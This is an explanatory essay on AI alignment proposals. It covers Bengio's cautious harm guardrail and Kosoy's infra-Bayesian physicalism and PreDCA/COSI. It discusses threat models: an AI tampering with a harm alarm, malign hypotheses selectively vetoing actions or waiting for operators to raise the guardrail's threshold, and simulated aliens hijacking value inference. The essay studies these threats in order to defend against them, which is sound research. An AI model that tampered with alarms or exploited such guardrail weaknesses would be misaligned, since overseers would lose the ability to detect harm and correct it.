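P(harm, on the true theory) ≤ max P(harm, on any theory in the set).

Acting with caution takes into account theories that make identical predictions about the data and disagree only about what counts as harm. It can therefore protect a user from some unobservable harms even though the AI never learns which theory is true.

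Bengio and colleagues apply this to an alarm that records harm. One theory defines harm as whatever hurts people, and another defines it as whatever the alarm records. While the alarm works, the data don't shift the odds between the two theories from the prior. If someone disables the alarm, the data fit the second theory better, and the true theory loses weight when it is most needed. With a small enough α, the guardrail's set will very probably include both theories until the alarm first fails. If the true theory counts tampering as harmful, the AI can avoid tampering before it happens.

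They tested the guardrail on a gambling game with ten levers. Each lever paid a random amount, and the machine exploded if a payment was too high. The game's designers meant this to represent a conflict between profit and safety. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 1 rarely blocked anything and often let the machine explode. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So the experiment illustrates the drawback of caution more clearly than its benefit. In 2025, Bengio and others proposed using their Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. They would also have to choose how cautious to make it.

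### Whether a malign hypothesis can veto every useful action

Since the guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm, a malign hypothesis in its set can block any action by assigning it a high estimate. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They note that some simple theories may imply that harmless actions are harmful and still fit any amount of data.

A user can refute a malign hypothesis if the harm it predicts is observable. Suppose the hypothesis is that a common antibiotic will kill every patient who takes it. The guardrail stops the AI from approving the drug, but the pharmacist using the AI approves it herself, and the patients' recovery refutes the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is instead that the drug harms patients in a way that will never show up in any data, their recovery can't refute it, and the guardrail never lets the AI approve the drug.

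Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the AI. This helps with unobservable harms only if the designers assume that the mentor's actions are harmless, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The assumption seems reasonable if the mentor is a careful pharmacist. But it removes the veto only for actions like those she has already taken, so the AI can again do little more than imitate her. A drug she has never approved could still be vetoed.

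A selective veto could be more useful to malign agents than a total one, because owners will soon replace an AI that refuses to do anything. If a hospital needs a new supplier and a malign hypothesis predicts harm from four of the five candidates, the AI will recommend the fifth and look merely careful. To prevent this, designers could have the AI ask the pharmacist whenever its hypotheses disagree about harm, instead of choosing whichever option none of them predicts will be harmful. If she had time to choose for herself, the malign agents could then only delay the decision.

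Designers could also raise α to exclude the malign hypothesis, which works if the true hypothesis has most of the weight. But if a malign hypothesis has 99.9% of the weight and the true one has 0.1%, any α high enough to exclude the malign one also excludes the true one. Vetoes and constant queries give designers a reason to raise α anyway. The paper's author described malign models that wait for the operators to "quietly increase alpha after the billionth query". An operator tired of false alarms might well do so, and could not tell from the data whether the true hypothesis was still in the set.

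## Identifying the user as a program and reading values from it

An AI that only imitates its user can do little that the user couldn't, and an AI that avoids every possible harm may do almost nothing. In Kosoy's own, more ambitious proposal for alignment, the AI infers its user's values from a program, the computation that the user's brain carries out, and then pursues those values. It uses the user's words and actions only as evidence about which program that is. Kosoy proposed the first version, PreDCA, in 2022 and has since revised and renamed the proposal.

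Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, set out the theory on which the proposal depends. It concerns what an AI's hypotheses should describe.

### Hypotheses that describe the world from outside

In most learning theory, a hypothesis predicts the AI's own inputs, which gives the AI's sensors a special place in the universe. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy illustrated the problem with a towel thrown over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. The AI then has to take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A program that generates camera images is barely longer with this rule than with ordinary physics alone, because "all pixels are black" is a simple condition to write. The same rule would be far more complicated to state in terms of particles, since nothing in physics distinguishes that camera from any other object.

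A physicalist hypothesis instead describes the whole universe, with the AI as one part of it. It covers both the universe's physical history and what every program would output. The AI is unsure about the outputs too, because it can't run every program. The hypothesis can also connect the outputs to the physical history. For example, if a laptop is testing whether a large number is prime, the AI may not know the answer, but it knows that the screen will show whatever the program outputs.

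Roughly, the universe is running a program if a different output from the program would have made the physical world different. Suppose a machine lights a lamp with probability 90% if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 20% if it outputs 0. The two probability distributions overlap by 30%, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 70%. If the lamp lit up equally often either way, it would give the AI no reason to think that the program was running. The theory gives only a minimum because a closer look at the world might always reveal something else that depends on the program.

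"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the AI handles uncertainty. It keeps a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, without judging which is right, and picks the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. The test for whether a program is running needs this. An AI that is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 can't consider how the world would look if the answer were 5, and Kosoy told a reader that with ordinary probabilities the test would count almost every program as running.

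The AI uses the same test to find itself. It knows its own source code, so it can check, for each universe it considers, whether that code is running and with what input. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the AI will see a red room, it supposes first that its code responds to a red room by raising the left arm, and then by raising the right. If the universe would differ between the two cases, the code is running there with a red room as its input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room.

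The hypothesis therefore no longer needs bridge rules, the instructions for translating physics into the AI's inputs, and this removes a large advantage of simulation hypotheses. In the made-up calculation for the Solomonoff prior, leaving out the bits for where and how to read the data cuts the true account to 300 bits and the malign one to 510, so the malign account goes from 140 bits shorter than the true one to 210 bits longer. But 300 of the malign account's bits were for picking the right learner to simulate. Agents with enough computing power to simulate every likely learner might not need those bits either, because a physicalist hypothesis fits the data as long as the universe runs the AI's program on that data somewhere. The malign account would then take 210 bits and be shorter again, so physicalism alone doesn't make simulation hypotheses improbable.

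In Kosoy's theory, a universe either runs the AI's program on a given input or it doesn't, so a universe with a million simulations of the AI gets no more weight than a universe with one. This would undermine Matolcsi's version of the malign argument, which relied on simulations outnumbering real cases. Kosoy argued on AXRP that nobody can say in general how many copies of a program are running. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is less clear how many copies are running on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors.

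### The steps of PreDCA

The name PreDCA stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. Suppose the woman who nursed her father switches on an AI in her study.

1. Precursor detection. The AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing. The woman is one, because she could have left the switch alone. So are the engineers who built the AI, and her cat, if it could have gnawed through the power cable. Even distant aliens count if they could have invaded Earth long ago.
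2. Classification. The AI picks out its user from among these precursors, mainly by how directly and quickly each one's actions affect it. The woman's actions reach it almost at once, while anything the aliens do would take ages. Kosoy's early version could also use a rough model of human thinking to exclude cats and aliens, but she later decided that this was unnecessary.
3. Assistance. The AI infers the woman's utility function from her program as it was before the AI existed, and acts to satisfy that function.

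An AI whose hypotheses begin with its own first input could not take the first step, because those hypotheses don't cover anything that happened earlier.

The restriction to the past removes a motive for corruption, because the AI serves the values of the woman's earlier program and so gains nothing by drugging her or pressuring her into saying yes. It also receives no reward signal that it could tamper with. The restriction is also less limiting than it seems, because a program determines what a person would do in every situation. If the AI knew the woman's program, it would know how she would have responded even to a choice that nobody had offered her.

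Martín Soto, who had summarized PreDCA for other alignment researchers, worried that this would make one person's present quirks permanent. Kosoy did not consider this lock-in a meaningful concern. She thinks people have reason to want an AI that serves their current values, and Soto granted that those values might include leaving some questions to later generations.

### Measuring agency and inferring a utility function

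PreDCA needs a way to tell which programs are agents and what they want. Kosoy gave formulas for both in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Let π be an agent's policy, U a utility function that scores every possible history between 0 and 1, and K the length of the shortest program that describes a thing. If the agent's prior over worlds is known, the score of U as an account of what the agent wants is

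score(U) = min K(π′) − K(U),

where the minimum is over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much U on average as π does. The AI attributes to the agent the utility function with the highest score. A good candidate is simple to state but hard to achieve as well as the agent achieves it.

Consider a woman who nearly always wins at chess. The figures are invented.

| What she might want | Length of the goal | Shortest program that does as well by that goal | Score |
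|---|---|---|---|
| To win at chess | 500 bits | 10,000 bits | 9,500 |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 0 |
| Nothing, because every outcome scores 0 | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| To lose at chess | 500 bits | 50 bits (it resigns at once) | −450 |

The last three rows correspond to Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, which did well because a planner and a reward function could have a very short combined description. They do badly on Kosoy's score, which measures how much of a complicated policy a simple goal can account for. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, she concludes that behaviour can reveal a utility function.

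The formula can do this because it makes the normative assumption that agents are good at getting what they want. If the woman wanted to lose but felt compelled to play winning moves, the formula would get her values wrong. Few people are like that, so the assumption is reasonable, but no observation of her games would reveal the error.

The example also assumes that K counts only programs fast enough to use. A slow program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game might be quite short, which would ruin the first row's score. Kosoy expects to replace K with a measure suited to computers with limited time, but she hasn't found one yet.

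A variant counts how few policies do as well as the agent:

log₂(1 / Pr[π′ achieves at least as much U as π]) − K(U),

where π′ is a policy drawn at random, with simpler policies more likely. If only one random policy in 2^9,000 won as often as the woman, wanting to win would score 9,000 − 500 = 8,500. Kosoy slightly prefers the first version because she knows more about its mathematical properties.

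To measure how agentic a policy is, she takes the best score it can get under any utility function and any prior:

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where M is a programming language that fixes the agent's prior over worlds. She interprets g as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A rock has a very short description, so its g is close to zero. For AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, g is infinite. An AI could calculate g for the programs that a universe runs and treat those above some threshold as agents.

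The formula should also help to locate the boundary between a person and her environment. Her inputs might be the light on her retinas or the signals at the edge of her brain, and her inner monologue might count as an output. Designers would not have to choose, because the AI would look for whichever computations the formula scores as an agent. Kosoy says she doesn't know how this would turn out for humans.

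Inference by this formula is still imprecise. Utility functions with the same optimal policy have the same first term, so only K(U) can distinguish them. Kosoy conjectured that any two utility functions that make the same ideal policy optimal must be nearly equivalent, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. She also points out that the AI can probably infer a utility function perfectly only when g is infinite, and an agent with infinite g is already optimal and needs no help. For a real person, errors in the inferred values might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more effectively. She proposes giving the AI an advantage, such as hardware that can run computations the person can't.

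A common objection is that people have no utility function. Kosoy replies that people recognise many of their irrational habits as irrational and then change them. She takes this as a sign that the habits come from limited computing power, limited information or noise rather than from what people want. She would extend the theory if people turn out to consist of several agents with different aims, but she prefers to start with the simplest model and see where it fails.

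### How an alien could become the user

The original Truman show hypothesis could assign any values to the person it described. PreDCA prevents this by using the formula to derive the woman's values from her program, so a hypothesis that describes her real brain cannot also assign her a desire for glass beads. For the AI to infer that desire, the hypothesis has to describe a universe that runs a different program, one whose values do include glass beads, and the AI has to mistake that program for its user.

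So the hypothesis must now include an alien mind near the AI, as well as the owners of the simulation and everything a loving daughter would do. If all of this follows from simple laws of physics, as Xu supposed for his simulators, including it may lower the hypothesis's prior weight by only a few bits.

The alien's performance is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. To play the daughter perfectly, the alien has to work out what a real daughter would do. If the alien would have acted differently had the daughter's program given different outputs, then the universe is also running her program by the theory's test. The AI may then find two agents instead of the one user it expected.

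Kosoy deals with such cases by discarding hypotheses. In her later set-up, the woman and the AI begin alone in a room. She can read everything the AI prints, and the AI can watch her through a camera, so each responds to the other within moments. Any agent whose causal loop with the AI is tight enough to meet a threshold counts as a possible user. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains several such agents or none.

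| What is running, according to the hypothesis | Possible users | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| The real woman | The woman | Serves her values |
| A full copy of her, run by a simulator outside the loop | The copy | Serves the copy's values, which are hers |
| A full copy of her, with the alien in the loop as well | Two | Discards the hypothesis |
| A copy too crude to count as an agent, with nobody else in the loop | None | Discards the hypothesis |
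| A copy too crude to count as an agent, with the alien in the loop | The alien | Makes glass beads |

In a forum discussion of these cases, Soto suggested to Kosoy that a simulator might make its own loop with the AI tighter than the woman's, for example by slowing the simulation so that it could read the AI's outputs sooner. Kosoy replied that this would not make the simulator the user, because the AI doesn't simply choose the agent with the tightest loop. If the woman is also within the threshold, there are two possible users and the AI discards the hypothesis.

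He then asked whether the simulator could push the woman outside the threshold. Kosoy thought not, because a simulation has to match reality in everything the AI can see, or the data will refute it. It therefore has to compute the AI responding to the woman as she responds to the AI, so she remains part of the interaction. Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't know every detail of the woman's brain, so the simulator could slow things down slightly in places the AI hasn't observed. Kosoy answered that a slight delay would leave her within the threshold. This is a good reply if the designers set the threshold with some margin.

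Kosoy herself raised the most serious case, in which the simulation contains only a coarse version of the user, good enough to fool the AI but too crude to register as an agent. The last row of the table is this case with the alien included. She suggested that designers might define a "coarse grained agent" and count such agents as possible users. Alternatively, anything able to imitate the user that well might have to be an agent with much the same values. She had no proof of either, and said that settling the question would probably require developing the mathematics further. The question matters a great deal for the Truman show hypothesis, because an alien actor could easily know in practice how daughters behave without running any particular daughter's program.

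Discarding hypotheses also risks losing the true one. If the woman's brother walks into the room while the AI is starting up, the true hypothesis may contain two possible users. The AI would then discard it, however well it had predicted the data, and keep only false ones. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy warns that designers must set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure that the room contains no other agents.

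Soto's broader worry was that the AI has to search an enormous space of hypotheses, so some attack might always get past any filters people designed. Kosoy replied that the wide variety of attacks doesn't rule out a cryptography-style proof of security against all of them. For now, her case rests on informal arguments like the ones she gave Soto.

### Where the extrapolation has gone

PreDCA still extrapolates from observables to unobservables, but it does so in steps, some of which give malign hypotheses less freedom than others. The AI must first infer from its observations which universe it is in and which programs that universe runs. Two universes can produce the same observations but run different programs, so the AI still has to rely on its prior in this step, and a malign hypothesis can still compete for weight.

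The AI must next work out the woman's whole program from what it knows of her past. Many programs would have done everything she did until the AI started but would behave differently afterwards. One might be kind to her neighbours until she turned seventy and cruel from then on. Kosoy would choose among such programs by their simplicity. The choice is also limited by the requirement that the physical world depend on the program's outputs in the right way, and brain scans could help show whether it does.

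The last step, from program to values, has changed the most. It corresponds to P(v | w), the factor that no data can alter. Previously, a malign hypothesis could include its own answer about what the person in its world valued. Under PreDCA, the designers fix the answer in advance with one formula for every world, so the agents inside a hypothesis can't choose it. They can only try to construct a world in which the formula picks out a program they like.

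That is a real improvement, but it makes the AI rely heavily on the formula. If the formula gets people's values wrong, for instance by treating a deep loyalty as a bias because the loyalty is complicated to describe, the AI will make the same mistake in every world it considers, and no observation will correct it. Kosoy accepts that philosophical argument alone can't show whether her theory is right. She proposes to develop the theory, check it against intuitive cases and cognitive science, and see what it implies about questions that now confuse people.

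### What counts as running, and what the AI can value

Soto also questioned the test for running programs. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory and another searches for a proof that the theory is consistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so anything in the world that depends on the first program's output also depends on the second's. Both programs then seem to pass the test even when a computer is running only one. Soto concluded that the test detects which programs' outputs the universe contains information about, which is slightly different from detecting which programs are running.

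Soto illustrated why this might matter with another pair of programs. One searches for a proof. The other simulates a room in which a person gets an electric shock if that search succeeds, and outputs whether the person screams. The two outputs carry the same information, so the AI might conclude that a computer doing plain mathematics contains someone in pain. Kosoy answered that simulating a person involves many other computations, such as everything the person does before and after the shock. The universe would have to depend on those too, and a search for a proof has nothing that corresponds to them. Soto accepted this.

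His other objection about computations was harder to answer. In Kosoy's theory, an AI's values concern which programs are running and what they output. Wanting someone to be happy means wanting the universe to run certain computations, whether in a brain or in a simulation. But in the original theory, running more programs could never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. The AI can never be certain that a program isn't running somewhere, and it plans for the worst case, so it has to assume that any program it dislikes is running. Disliking the program then has no effect, because the AI can do nothing about it.

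The principle has strange consequences for an agent that cares only about experiencing a red room and experiencing a green one. It must rank having both experiences at least as high as having only one, and having either one at least as high as having neither, however unpleasant the green room is. More generally, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and adding another world can never be bad, even if everyone in it suffers. The woman presumably wishes her father had not been in pain, but an AI bound by the principle could not represent that wish as it stands.

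Kosoy and Appel suggested that people might not be perfect physicalists, that something might be wrong with the theory, or that people should accept the odd consequences. Soto thought the problem was too deeply built into the theory to patch. In 2023 Kosoy considered letting the AI ignore the user's negative preferences about computations, and hoped that this would make little difference because the AI would have no strong reason to create what the user dislikes. But the AI would also have no reason to relieve existing pain, and many people would want it to do that more than almost anything else.

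She later announced a solution that seemed satisfactory to her. In a review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she said monotonicity had been by far the biggest issue with the theory. An article on a non-monotonic version followed in April 2025.

### Later versions and Kosoy's conditions for building one

By 2023 Kosoy had changed PreDCA's name to Physicalist Superimitation. A superimitator receives someone's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively. The new version doesn't search for precursors separately. For each hypothesis, the AI finds all the agents, identifies the user by the causal loop, discards the hypothesis if it has no user or several, and infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest average utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of each hypothesis's own user. Since the utility functions in her formulas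 run from 0 to 1, a malign hypothesis can't dominate the average by implying unlimited stakes.

Kosoy thought a plain average was probably not the best rule. She suggested following it with a round of Nash bargaining, a standard method for dividing gains fairly, among the possible users in different hypotheses. If they couldn't agree on something better, the AI would keep the policy it had already chosen. An alien who had passed every earlier test would also take part.

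The 2023 version also addresses the AI's beliefs. An AI that has identified the right user can still harm her if it thinks it is in a simulation and has false expectations about what will happen there. Kosoy therefore calls an AI aligned if it does what is best according to the user's values and beliefs, with those beliefs updated on any extra evidence the AI has. To show that her AI would meet this standard, she relies on a conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar conclusions.

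She supports the conjecture by arguing that physicalists would not disagree about simulators the way the Holy One and the milkmaid would. The AI watches its user closely, so anyone who simulates the AI must also simulate the user. A user who reasoned as a physicalist would know this and would take the simulation exactly as seriously as the AI does. The AI could still come to believe in simulators, but the user would agree with it.

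This depends on the simulated user being detailed enough for the real user to identify with, so the coarse simulation is a problem here too. It also depends on the user reasoning like a physicalist, which most people don't do and might not do even after careful reflection. Kosoy left open whether the theory should treat people as physicalists or as agents who privilege their own point of view. The priors would also have to be similar, and she acknowledged that differences between them matter when some mistakes are irreversible.

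Physicalist Superimitation has since been renamed again, to computational superimitation (COSI), and infra-Bayesian physicalism is now called formal computational realism. In 2023 Kosoy described the proposal as an informal model inspired by mathematical ideas. She planned to develop it into a rigorous model with unrealistic assumptions, then a more realistic one, and then a working system. She has specified what the AI should optimise, but nobody yet has an algorithm that could optimise it on a real computer.

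In 2026 another researcher worried that COSI makes assumptions that very few people understand well enough to question, and hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide by themselves that it was ready and build a superintelligent AI on it. Kosoy replied that she and her research group, CORAL, do hope to build one, but only once the theory is much more developed. They would also have to reduce its assumptions to a simple core, work out what those assumptions imply, and connect them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Finally, they would have to build scaled-down models and examine them with interpretability tools derived from the theory.

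Her final condition is that it is no longer feasible to wait for stronger evidence, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause. She said her group would support a global moratorium that also covered its own work. Without a moratorium, the group would not commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come.
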